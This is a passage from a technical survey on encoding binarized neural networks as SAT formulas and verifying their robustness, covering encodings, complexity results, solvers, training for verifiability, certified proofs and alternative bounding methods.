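The folded threshold is μ − b − σγ/α = −0.1 + 0.5 − 1.667 = −1.267, which rounds up to C = −1. With n = 2, this gives k = ⌈(−1 + 2)/2⌉ = 1. The literals are u₁ and ¬u₂, because the second weight is negative. At least one of them must be true, so the block computes

u₁ ∨ ¬u₂

or, in words, "x₁ or not x₂". Evaluating the original real-valued block on all four inputs confirms this:

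| x₁ | x₂ | y | z | Output | u₁ ∨ ¬u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2.5 | −0.044 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.196 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 | 1 |

The same block shows why the direction of the inequality matters. If α is −0.12, the condition becomes x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, which always holds, so the block outputs +1 on every input. The printed formula would instead require x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2 and give the wrong output on three of the four inputs.

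### Naming intermediate results

In general k lies well between 1 and n, and the neuron no longer reduces to a single clause. Without extra variables, the majority of 21 inputs already needs 352,716 clauses. Tseitin (1968), in *On the Complexity of Derivation in Propositional Calculus*, described a way around this kind of growth: give every subformula a variable of its own, and add clauses that force the variable to equal the subformula's value. For a gate g with inputs a and b, three clauses are enough:

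- g ⇔ (a ∧ b) becomes (¬g ∨ a) ∧ (¬g ∨ b) ∧ (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b).
- g ⇔ (a ∨ b) becomes (g ∨ ¬a) ∧ (g ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬g ∨ a ∨ b).

A NOT gate needs no extra variable, because the clauses can use the negated literal directly. A circuit with s two-input AND and OR gates, plus any number of NOT gates, therefore becomes a formula with s extra variables and 3s clauses. For each setting of the circuit's inputs, exactly one assignment of the extra variables satisfies these clauses, because they fix the value of every gate.

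To prove that a formula is true under every assignment, Tseitin added one more clause stating that the whole formula is false. He showed that the resulting clauses contradict each other exactly when the original formula is always true. Verification by searching for a counterexample works the same way.

The method applies to any arithmetic that a circuit can perform. Goyal and Dutta point out that this includes linear constraints on bounded integers. A circuit multiplies the binary numbers by constants, adds the products and compares the total with a limit, and the clauses describe that circuit.

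### Counting with a sequential counter

Narodytska and colleagues encoded the neurons with a circuit that keeps a running count. Sinz had introduced this circuit for general use in SAT solving in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*. It has a variable r(i, j) for each i from 1 to n and each j from 1 to k, and r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. For a given i, these variables write the count in unary, so a count of 2 appears as two ones followed by zeros.

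The example neuron of Shi and colleagues, which outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true, has n = 3 and k = 2. For the input A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, the counter takes these values:

| Literal read | Value | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right entry, r(3, 2), is the neuron's output.

Each row follows from the one above it. The count of the first i literals is at least j if the count of the first i − 1 was already at least j, or if that count was at least j − 1 and literal i is true:

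r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (ℓᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1))

For j ≥ 2, this takes four clauses:

- ¬r(i−1, j) ∨ r(i, j)
- ¬ℓᵢ ∨ ¬r(i−1, j−1) ∨ r(i, j)
- ¬r(i, j) ∨ r(i−1, j) ∨ ℓᵢ
- ¬r(i, j) ∨ r(i−1, j) ∨ r(i−1, j−1)

The first two clauses prevent the counter from undercounting, and the last two prevent it from overcounting. For j = 1 the rule is r(i, 1) ⇔ r(i−1, 1) ∨ ℓᵢ, which takes three clauses. The counter starts with r(1, 1) ⇔ ℓ₁ and with r(1, j) false for every larger j, and two final clauses set the output v equal to r(n, k).

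In total, a neuron uses nk extra variables and 4nk − n − 3k + 4 clauses. The majority of 21 inputs, with k = 11, needs 231 variables and 874 clauses. A neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50 needs 5,000 variables and 19,754 clauses, so a layer of 100 such neurons needs half a million variables and nearly two million clauses. Narodytska and colleagues encoded networks with four internal blocks, one of 200 neurons and three of 100. Their formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average, and the largest had about 12 million clauses.

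Sinz's original version is about half as long because it only has to enforce that at most k literals are true. It keeps only the clauses that prevent the counter from being lower than the actual count. *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdos Discrepancy Properties* (2014) notes that a counter variable can then be true although the actual count is lower. This is harmless when the constraint simply has to hold. But a neuron's output can be 0 or 1, and later neurons may use it with positive or negative weights, so the encoding also needs the clauses that Sinz's version omits.

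Shorter encodings exist, and the table compares some of them for the simpler constraint that at most k of n variables are true. The last column concerns unit propagation, the basic inference step of a SAT solver, which sets the remaining literal of a clause to true when all the others are false. With some encodings, this step alone can detect that more than k variables are true, or set the rest to false once k are true, while with others the solver may have to search.

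| Encoding | Clauses | Extra variables | Unit propagation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every set of k + 1 variables | number of ways to choose k + 1 from n | 0 | Yes |
| Sequential counter | 2nk + n − 3k − 1 | (n − 1)k | Yes |
| Adding circuit with binary count | at most 7n − 3⌊log₂ n⌋ − 6 | 2n − 2 | No |

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) instead encoded binarized neurons with cardinality networks, circuits that partly sort the bits and need on the order of n(log k)² clauses and variables. *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026) reduced the number of clauses to about 4n when k is small compared with n, and to about 2n when k is smaller still, though unit propagation is not enough for these encodings either. The improvement helps less with a typical binarized neuron. If its folded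 threshold C is near 0, then k is near n/2, where the adding circuit is still the smallest known encoding.

One can also leave the constraint as it is. A solver that accepts linear inequalities over bits needs just two for each neuron, which Jia and Rinard give in a form equivalent to

ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ ≥ k·v and ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ ≤ (k − 1) + (n − k + 1)·v

If v is 1, the first inequality requires at least k true literals and the second always holds. If v is 0, the first always holds and the second allows at most k − 1 true literals. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended the standard file format for SAT solvers so that a neuron takes one line, which lists its literals, threshold and output variable.

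### Building the circuit first

*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents an encoding developed independently of Narodytska and colleagues' at about the same time. It treats the network as digital hardware. Each neuron compares every input bit with the corresponding weight bit using an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when the two bits are equal. The neuron then counts the ones and tests whether they make up at least half of the results.

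In their example, a neuron has inputs +1, −1, +1, +1 with weights +1, −1, −1, +1, and a bias of −1, which they treat as the weight of an extra input that is always +1. The weighted sum is 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is +1. In bits, the inputs and weights agree in three of the five positions, which is at least half, so the output is again +1. Since the weights are constants, each XNOR gate reduces to an input or its negation, which gives the same cardinality constraint as before.

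Their tool connects the neuron circuits in the same arrangement as the network's neurons and adds a circuit that tests for the undesired behaviour. The combined circuit, which hardware engineers call a miter, has a single output that should always be 0. Standard chip-design software turns this circuit into a CNF formula, and a SAT solver looks for an input that makes the output 1.

Cheng and colleagues shortened the formula by sharing counters between neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on some group of inputs, they have the same number of matches there, so one counter can serve both. The table shows the weight bits of three neurons in their example, with the bias as input 0.

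| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 can share a count over inputs 0 and 2, and neurons 2 and 3 can share one over inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5. The total for neuron 2 is the sum of the two shared counts. This sharing reduces the number of bits counted in the layer from 18 to 12. Finding even the single group that saves the most is NP-hard, so Cheng and colleagues used a fast greedy search that does not guarantee the best result.

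### Convolution, pooling and the choice of a class

Image networks often use convolutional layers, in which a small pattern of weights slides across the image and produces one output at each position. Each output is an ordinary neuron whose inputs come only from one window. For example, a 3 by 3 window over 64 input channels gives a constraint with 576 literals. The encoding repeats this constraint for every position, with the same signs and threshold but different variables.

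At the edge of an image, the window extends beyond the pixels, and networks usually fill the gap with zeros. Activations of ±1 cannot be zero, so *FINN* requires padding with +1 or −1 instead. Jia and Rinard avoid the problem by using 0 and 1 as the activations, so a padded position adds nothing to the sum. They also allow weights of 0, which remove an input from the constraint. A weight of −1 still contributes a negated literal.

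Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each window. For bits, the largest value is 1 if any of them is 1, so max-pooling is an OR, and a 2 by 2 window takes five clauses. Many binarized networks pool the integer sums before normalization and the sign step. *FINN* shows that pooling afterwards gives the same result without retraining, because the maximum of several sums reaches a threshold exactly when at least one of them does. But if the normalization scale is negative, the neuron outputs 1 when the maximum, and therefore every sum, is at or below a threshold, so the OR becomes an AND.

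The output layer computes a score for each class and chooses the largest. The scores include real-valued biases, but the encoding needs only their order. Class i scores at least as high as class j when

(aᵢ − aⱼ) · x ≥ bⱼ − bᵢ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are now the two classes' lists of weights and the dot stands for the weighted sum. Inputs on which the two classes have the same weight cancel. Suppose m inputs remain. For each of them, take the input bit if its weight is +1 for class i and −1 for class j, and the negated bit otherwise. If T of these m literals are true, the left side is 2(2T − m), so class i scores at least as high when

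T ≥ ⌈m/2 + (bⱼ − bᵢ)/4⌉

Comparing two classes' scores takes one more cardinality constraint. Narodytska and colleagues give an example with two inputs, in which class 1 has weights 1 and −1 and bias −0.5, and class 2 has weights −1 and 1 and bias 0.2. Here m = 2 and the threshold is ⌈1 + 0.175⌉ = 2, so the network chooses class 1 exactly when u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 0. With more classes, the formula compares every pair and selects the class that wins all of its comparisons. Narodytska and colleagues assume that no two scores are equal. Without that assumption, the formula also needs the network's rule for ties.

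If batch normalization in the output layer gave each class its own scale, the bits would have unequal real weights and these comparisons would no longer be counts. Jia and Rinard therefore use the same scale for all classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this restriction did not reduce the test accuracy of one of their networks, which was 55.22% with a shared scale and 54.74% with separate scales.

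### The XOR network and a proof by hand

In the two-layer XOR network, h₁ is the OR of x and y, and h₂ is their AND. The output o is 1 when h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1, which is the same as h₁ + ¬h₂ ≥ 2, so o is h₁ ∧ ¬h₂. To prove that the output cannot be 1 when the inputs are equal, one adds clauses for x = y and o = 1 to the network's formula and shows that it is then unsatisfiable.

| Part | Clauses |
|---|---|
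| h₁ ⇔ (x ∨ y) | (1) ¬x ∨ h₁, (2) ¬y ∨ h₁, (3) ¬h₁ ∨ x ∨ y |
| h₂ ⇔ (x ∧ y) | (4) ¬h₂ ∨ x, (5) ¬h₂ ∨ y, (6) h₂ ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y |
| o ⇔ (h₁ ∧ ¬h₂) | (7) ¬o ∨ h₁, (8) ¬o ∨ ¬h₂, (9) o ∨ ¬h₁ ∨ h₂ |
| x = y | (10) ¬x ∨ y, (11) x ∨ ¬y |
| o = 1 | (12) o |

The derivation takes five steps:

1. By clause 12, o is true, so clause 7 gives h₁ and clause 8 gives ¬h₂.
2. Since h₁ is true, clause 3 gives x ∨ y.
3. Clause 11 is x ∨ ¬y. Together with x ∨ y, it gives x, whatever the value of y.
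4. Since x is true, clause 10 gives y.
5. Since x and y are both true, clause 6 gives h₂, which contradicts ¬h₂.

No assignment satisfies all twelve clauses, so the property holds. Every step uses the same rule: if one clause contains p and another contains ¬p, we can join their remaining literals into a new clause. Logicians now call this resolution, but Tseitin called it annihilation. He stated that a set of clauses is contradictory exactly when repeated use of the rule leads to the empty clause.

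Clause 3 stops h₁ from being true when both inputs are 0. Without it, the proof fails, because the assignment x = y = 0, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0, o = 1 satisfies the other eleven clauses. A solver would report this assignment as a counterexample, even though the network outputs 0 on that input.

### Properties as formulas

Once Net(x, o) is available, each property needs only a few additional constraints. For robustness on 0/1 inputs, let g be the given input and c the network's answer on it. Since g is constant, position i differs from g when the literal dᵢ is true, where dᵢ is xᵢ if gᵢ = 0 and ¬xᵢ if gᵢ = 1. A counterexample with at most k flips is a solution of

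Net(x, o) ∧ (d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ k) ∧ (o ≠ c)

The limit on the Hamming distance is therefore another cardinality constraint, and because it must always hold, Sinz's shorter counter is enough. For 256-pixel images and at most three flips, the counter takes 1,782 clauses, whereas writing one clause for every set of four pixels would take about 175 million.

With integer pixels, the image x is constant and the solver chooses a change τᵢ for each pixel. If ε is the largest change allowed and c is now the image's true label, the formula is

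Net(x + τ, o) ∧ (−ε ≤ τᵢ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + τᵢ ≤ 255 for every i) ∧ (o ≠ c)

The condition on xᵢ + τᵢ ensures that the changed pixels are still valid grey levels. The formula only has to encode that some other class beats c, not a full ranking of the classes.

How the formula represents pixels depends on the network's first layer. Narodytska and colleagues began their networks with a normalization and sign step that reduces each grey pixel to one bit, which lowered accuracy by less than one percent. Suppose this step outputs 1 for values of at least 127.5, and a pixel's value is 126. With ε = 1, the pixel can range from 125 to 127, so its bit remains 0. With ε = 3, it can reach 129, so the solver may choose either value for the bit. The formula therefore encodes the limit on pixel changes by fixing some bits and leaving the others free.

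Jia and Rinard keep more information about each pixel by writing its allowed range in unary. If a pixel can be 125, 126 or 127, its value is 125 + t₁ + t₂, and the clause t₁ ∨ ¬t₂ allows t₂ to be 1 only when t₁ is 1, so each value has only one representation. Every t enters the first layer with weight +1 or −1, so the neurons there remain cardinality constraints. Ordinary binary digits would have weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and require an adding circuit. The unary method needs up to 2ε bits per pixel. To reduce this, Jia and Rinard make the network round its inputs to steps slightly larger than 2ε, so that a changed pixel can take at most two rounded values.

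A universal perturbation is a single change τ that makes the network misclassify a large share ρ of a whole set of images. The formula contains a copy of the network for each of the N images, and all copies share the same τ. A bit qᵢ is true when image i plus τ is a valid image and the network misclassifies it, and the last constraint is

q₁ + … + q_N ≥ ρN

If one copy has 5 million clauses, a set of 200 images leads to a formula of about a billion clauses.

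For equivalence, two networks read the same input variables:

Net₁(x, o₁) ∧ Net₂(x, o₂) ∧ (o₁ ≠ o₂)

Narodytska and colleagues suggest also using this formula to check whether the order of two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating an image, matters. One can treat each order, followed by the same network, as a separate network and compare the two.

### When one neuron outputs a real number

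*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) calls a network strictly binarized if all its layers except the output layer belong to binary blocks, and partially binarized if it also has other layers, such as ReLU layers. The encoding can handle real-valued scores in the output layer because it only compares them, but a single real-valued output inside the network breaks several steps of the translation.

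If the two-input block above ended in a ReLU instead of a sign, its output would be 0, 0.076 or 0.196, which is too many values for one 0/1 variable. Normalization would also no longer fold into a threshold. For example, doubling both α and γ leaves the sign of z unchanged on every input but doubles the ReLU's output, so later neurons would receive different numbers.

The next neuron's constraint also fails. If that neuron adds the ReLU's output to a ±1 value, the sum is no longer always an integer, and rounding the threshold can change the result. For example, a sum of 1.196 reaches a threshold of 1.1 but not the rounded threshold of 2. A sequential counter cannot add non-integer values, and an OR cannot select the largest of them, as max-pooling requires.

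Neurons that do not depend on the ReLU keep their clauses, and Tseitin's method still works if a circuit can do the new arithmetic. Two bits are enough to distinguish the three outputs in this small block, but a ReLU neuron with n binary inputs and arbitrary real weights can have up to 2ⁿ different outputs.

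## How the formulas are solved and what has been verified

How long it takes to solve a network's formula depends strongly on the solver and on how the network was trained.

### The worst case

Deciding whether a binarized network can output +1 is NP-complete. To prove this, Goyal and Dutta showed how to turn any CNF formula into a network that outputs +1 on exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. Each clause becomes one neuron. With +1 for true and −1 for false, the clause x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ becomes

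sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2)

The sum is −1 if all three variables are false and at least +1 otherwise. A clause with t literals needs a bias of t − 1. Goyal and Dutta use a separate neuron for each negation, but a weight of −1 on the clause neuron has the same effect. One last neuron combines the outputs c₁, …, cₘ of the m clause neurons:

sign(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1))

If every clause is true, this sum is 1. Each false clause lowers it by 2, so even one false clause makes the output −1.

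For example, the formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ r) becomes two clause neurons, c₁ = sign(p + q + 1) and c₂ = sign(−p + r + 1), which feed the output neuron sign(c₁ + c₂ − 1). If p and r are +1 and q is −1, all three sums are 1 and the network outputs +1.

Depth is not the source of the difficulty, because the construction needs only two layers of neurons once negations are negative weights.

Checking robustness can be just as hard. Goyal and Dutta considered an attacker who can set each pixel in a rectangle of an image to any grey level. Deciding whether the attacker can change the network's answer is NP-complete. In the proof, the rectangle covers the whole image and the first layer turns each pixel into a bit, so the attacker can give the formula's variables any values.

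The problem becomes easy if the whole rectangle must have a single colour c. Each first-layer neuron's sum is then a linear function of c, so its output changes at most once as c increases, at a changeover value. Between neighbouring changeover values, no neuron in the network changes its output. If the first layer has N neurons, running the network at each changeover value and once in each gap is enough, which takes at most 2N + 1 runs for each position of the rectangle.

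### How a solver searches

Modern SAT solvers mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, which repeats three steps:

1. **Branching:** choose a variable that has no value yet and give it one.
2. **Propagation:** use unit propagation to fill in every value that now follows.
3. **Clause learning:** if a clause becomes false, trace which choices led to the conflict, add a new clause that forbids this combination, and undo the choices.

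The example neuron's output v is 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. To check whether it can output 0 when A is 1 or C is 0, we give the solver the neuron's constraint and the clauses ¬v and A ∨ ¬C.

Suppose the solver first tries B = 1. Since v is 0, at most one of A, B and ¬C can be true, so propagation gives A = 0 and C = 1, which makes A ∨ ¬C false. The only choice so far was B = 1, so the solver learns the clause ¬B and sets B to 0. If it then tries A = 1, the neuron's constraint forces C = 1, and everything is satisfied. The answer is A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, an input on which the neuron outputs 0.

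One failed attempt ruled out all four inputs with B = 1. In a larger formula, a learned clause of three literals rules out an eighth of all assignments for the rest of the search. A solver that learns enough short clauses can finish after checking a tiny fraction of the assignments, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it will find such clauses.

### First results on handwritten digits

Narodytska and colleagues tested their encoding on plain MNIST digits, rotated digits and digits with a picture in the background. Their networks had 500 neurons in four internal blocks and correctly classified 95.7%, 71% and 70% of the respective test images. From each collection they took 200 correctly classified images and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. Each method had 300 seconds per image to find a change that caused a misclassification or prove that there was none. The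 table shows how many images each method resolved within the limit.

| Images | Allowed change | SAT solver | Integer programming | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 180 | 130 | 171 |
| Plain | 3 | 187 | 148 | 181 |
| Plain | 5 | 191 | 165 | 188 |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 125 | 197 |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 | 155 | 198 |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 170 | 198 |
| Background | 1 | 191 | 143 | 191 |
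| Background | 3 | 107 | 67 | 119 |
| Background | 5 | 104 | 70 | 116 |

On plain and rotated digits, larger changes made the problem easier, as one would expect if most images have a counterexample that becomes easier to find. The background images were the hardest to perturb, so the solver more often had to prove that no counterexample existed. With a change of 1, the SAT solver proved the network robust on 138 background images and found counterexamples for the other 53 it settled, since even a single grey level can be enough to flip a pixel's bit in these networks. It proved robustness on only 20 images with a change of 3, and on three images with a change of 5.

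The guided search in the last column splits the formula in two. The generator contains the limits on the pixels and the first block of neurons. The verifier contains the remaining blocks and the condition that the answer is wrong. The two parts share only the outputs of the first block, 200 bits in this network. The search then runs as follows:

1. Find an allowed image and the first-block outputs it produces.
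2. Fix those outputs and check whether the verifier formula is satisfiable. If it is, the image is a counterexample.
3. If it is not, extract a subset of the fixed bits that already makes the formula unsatisfiable.
4. Add a clause to the generator that forbids this combination of bits, and start again.

If the generator becomes unsatisfiable, the network is robust on the image. The third step saves most of the work because each new clause can exclude many combinations at once. If 12 of the 200 bits are enough to rule out a wrong answer, the clause excludes all 2¹⁸⁸ combinations that share those 12 bits. On plain digits with a change of 1, guided search averaged 34 seconds for the images it settled, compared with 77 seconds for the SAT solver, but it settled nine fewer images.

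### A solver that works on neurons

Jia and Rinard extended the MiniSat solver to store each neuron as a single constraint instead of the many clauses of a sequential counter. Their version, MiniSatCS, counts how many of the neuron's literals are already true and how many are false. These two counts are enough for propagation in both directions. The table shows the rules for a neuron that outputs 1 when at least 50 of its 100 literals are true.

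| Known so far | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 50 literals are true | The output is 1 |
| 51 literals are false | The output is 0 |
| The output is 1 and 50 literals are false | All other literals are true |
| The output is 0 and 49 literals are true | All other literals are false |

Branching and clause learning stay the same. When a neuron forces a value, the solver can write the reason as an ordinary clause, so it creates only the clauses it needs.

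Jia and Rinard compared solvers on the same networks. On one convolutional network for MNIST, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per image on average, compared with 226 seconds for MiniSat with sequential counters, 147 seconds for the general-purpose solver Z3, and 34 seconds for RoundingSat. RoundingSat is a pseudo-Boolean solver that represents each neuron as two linear inequalities. It supports arbitrary integer weights, which is not needed for these neurons. MiniSatCS was the fastest in every comparison, by factors of 1.35 to about 5,100.

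### Training networks that are easier to verify

A faster solver was not enough for larger networks, so Jia and Rinard also changed how they trained the networks. Their smaller network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, followed by fully connected layers of 100 and 10 units. The larger one has four convolutional layers with 32, 32, 64 and 64 channels, followed by fully connected layers of 512, 512 and 10 units.

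The first change concerns sparsity, the share of weights that are 0 and so drop out of the neurons' constraints. The usual method sets a weight to 0 when its underlying real value is small, but this leaves the convolutional layers dense. Those layers matter most because the network reuses each of their weights at many positions in the image. Jia and Rinard's method, BinMask, trains a second number for each weight that determines whether to keep it. The table compares the two methods on the smaller network, using 40 MNIST images with a one-hour limit per image.

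| Method | Zero weights in each of the four layers | Zero weights overall | Mean solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weights set to 0 | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 81% | 756 s | 97.59% |
| BinMask | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% | 84% | 0.002 s | 97.35% |

The overall sparsity is nearly the same, but verification is several hundred thousand times faster.

The second change lowers the neurons' thresholds. Jia and Rinard write a neuron as "at most b of these literals are true" and add a penalty during training whenever b exceeds 5. When b is small, a few true literals are enough to determine the output. The hardest case is a threshold near half the number of literals, because the most literals must then be assigned before the output is determined.

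On the larger network for MNIST digits, the penalty reduced the average b from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Without the penalty, many images had reached the one-hour limit. Test accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, solving time fell from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds, but accuracy fell much more than on MNIST, from 53.91% to 35.17%.

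Jia and Rinard then compared their large binarized networks with published results for real-valued networks of the same architecture. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.3 is about 76 of 255 grey levels.

| Images | Allowed change | Binarized: verified accuracy | Binarized: time | Real-valued: verified accuracy | Real-valued: timed out | Real-valued: time |
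|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.68% | 0.11 s | 95.6% | 0% | 157 s |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.59% | 0.12 s | 59.6% | 24.1% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 30.49% | 0.18 s | 41.4% | 9.6% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 22.55% | 0.18 s | 19.8% | 5.4% | 422 s |

The binarized networks were verified more than a thousand times faster. They also had higher verified accuracy in two of the four rows, but in both rows, timeouts of the verifier used on the real-valued networks could account for the whole difference. The real-valued networks may therefore be equally robust or more so.

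The results also show why failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness. On MNIST with a change of 0.3, a standard gradient-based attack left 87.90% of the images correctly classified. The verified figure is 77.59%, so the attack missed a counterexample for about a thousand of the 10,000 test images. Such attacks are harder to run on step activations because the slope is zero almost everywhere and the attack has to use an approximation. Jia and Rinard improved this approximation for training and, towards the end, also trained on counterexamples from their verifier. Together, these changes to training raised verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 11.13% to 22.55%.

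Exact encodings also make it easy to combine networks. Jia and Rinard verified a pair of MNIST networks that rejects an image if the two disagree, so a successful attack has to make both give the same wrong answer. This was possible for 17.21% of the images, compared with 33.58% and 22.41% for the individual networks.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but a solver's report that none exists depends on a long chain of inferences made by a complicated program. SAT solvers can write these inferences to a file, called a proof, for a separate program to check. The standard file format cannot record an inference drawn directly from a neuron, so MiniSatCS, which makes such inferences, cannot produce these proofs.

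Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that handles neurons directly and extended the proof format to support this. In the search on the example neuron, the solver used v = 0 and B = 1 to infer A = 0. The proof records this as the clause ¬A ∨ ¬B, with a reference to the neuron and to the clause ¬v. To verify the clause, the checker assumes that A and B are both 1. Two literals are then true, so the neuron must output 1. This contradicts ¬v, so the checker accepts the clause. Yang and colleagues also proved the checker correct, down to its machine code.

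They tested the system on 960 robustness problems, of which 125 were unsatisfiable and so needed a proof. The table compares the system with RoundingSat and with CaDiCaL, a leading solver for ordinary clauses. Each solver had its own proof checker and a limit of 500 seconds.

| Solver | Problems solved | Solved with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, on clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, on linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
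| Yang and colleagues, on neurons | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved nearly all the formulas, but its proof checker often ran out of time. When each neuron is encoded as a single constraint, the proofs are compact enough to check quickly.

The new solver is also about twice as fast as MiniSatCS when neither has to produce a proof. One difference is that the new solver learns shorter clauses. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 50 has output 0 although 70 of its literals are true. Any 50 of these are enough to explain the conflict. MiniSatCS puts all 70 into the learned clause, whereas the new solver includes only 50, and a shorter clause rules out more assignments.

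During development, the proof checks exposed a mistake in the solver. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver restates its constraint in terms of the negated literals. The code negated the literals but did not update the record of which assignments should raise the count of true literals, so the solver could draw false conclusions from a correct formula. Yang and colleagues note that this error would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. They have since used the same solver for certified counting.

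### Integer programming

Integer programming maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For verification, the expression is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. If its maximum is 0 or less, no allowed change to the input gives that wrong class a higher score than the correct one.

Solvers first drop the whole-number requirement, which gives an easier problem and an upper bound on the true maximum. If the bound is too high to settle the question, they split the problem into cases, for example by setting one neuron to 0 and then to 1. Neurons make this bound weak. For the neuron with 100 literals and a threshold of 50, the two inequalities from the previous section are

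ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₁₀₀ ≥ 50v and ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₁₀₀ ≤ 49 + 51v

If fractions are allowed and every literal is ½, the output v can be anything from 1/51 to 1, so the next layer receives almost no information about v.

Earlier versions solved a separate integer program for each wrong class, nine for digits. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) include the choice of wrong class in a single program. They also add inequalities that they derive one layer at a time. For example, if the pixels can change by a total of at most ε and every weight is −1, 0 or +1, a first-layer neuron's weighted sum can change by at most ε. If that sum is further than ε from the neuron's threshold, the neuron's output is fixed. Knowing which outputs are fixed in one layer helps identify fixed outputs in the next. The method then looks for pairs of neurons for which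 some combination of outputs is impossible.

Kim and Luedtke trained nine MNIST networks and tested each on ten images, one for each digit. They limited the total change across all pixels, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. The table gives the average of the largest limits they could verify, with up to an hour for each attempt.

| Neurons in hidden layers | Nine separate programs | Single program | Single program with added inequalities |
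|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 2.95 | 4.30 | 5.45 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 3.88 |

The added inequalities help most in deep networks. On 445 test problems, they raised the number solved from 376 to 431 and reduced the typical number of cases the solver examined from about 9,200 to 7. Inequalities from earlier work that describe each neuron separately did not help.

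These limits are small compared with those of Jia and Rinard, but Kim and Luedtke did not train their networks for robustness or fast verification, and they did not compare their method with a SAT solver. The main advantage of their method is that the same program can limit the largest change to any pixel, the sum of the changes, or their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares).

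### Bounds from polynomial optimization

One can also give up exactness to get a better bound. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, describe a neuron with sum b and output a = ±1 by two polynomial conditions:

a² = 1 and a·b ≥ 0

The first constraint makes a either +1 or −1, and the second gives it the same sign as b. If b is 0, both outputs are allowed. Allowing both can only add possible behaviours, so it cannot lead to a false proof of robustness. The task is then to minimise the correct class's lead over a wrong one.

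Finding this minimum exactly is hard, so the method computes a lower bound with semidefinite programming. Roughly speaking, it replaces each ±1 variable with a vector of length 1 and each product of two variables with the inner product of their vectors. For example, the minimum of xy + yz + xz is −1 when x, y and z are each ±1, because at least two of the three variables must be equal. The semidefinite bound is −1.5, which three unit vectors at 120° to each other attain. This is much closer than the bound of −3 from a simple linear relaxation that lets each product vary freely between −1 and 1.

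If the lower bound on the lead is positive, the network is robust against that wrong class. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues tighten the bound by adding redundant conditions, which follow from the others in the exact problem but not in the relaxed one. They keep the computation manageable by using the fact that many pairs of variables never occur together. Their bounds were up to 55% more accurate than those from linear relaxations. They report average speedups of 4.5 times for limits on each pixel and 11.4 times for limits on Euclidean length. The method also accepts continuous pixel values, which the SAT encodings first have to round.

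### Searching with special hardware

Two papers from 2026 use Ising machines, devices that search for low values of a quadratic expression over bits. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to express the search for the smallest set of pixel flips that changes the answer in this form. Every rule of the network becomes a penalty that is 0 if the bits obey the rule and positive otherwise. For an AND gate g with inputs a and b, a suitable penalty is

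ab − 2ag − 2bg + 3g

The penalty is 0 when g equals a ∧ b and at least 1 otherwise, so a total penalty of 0 means the bits describe a correct run of the network.

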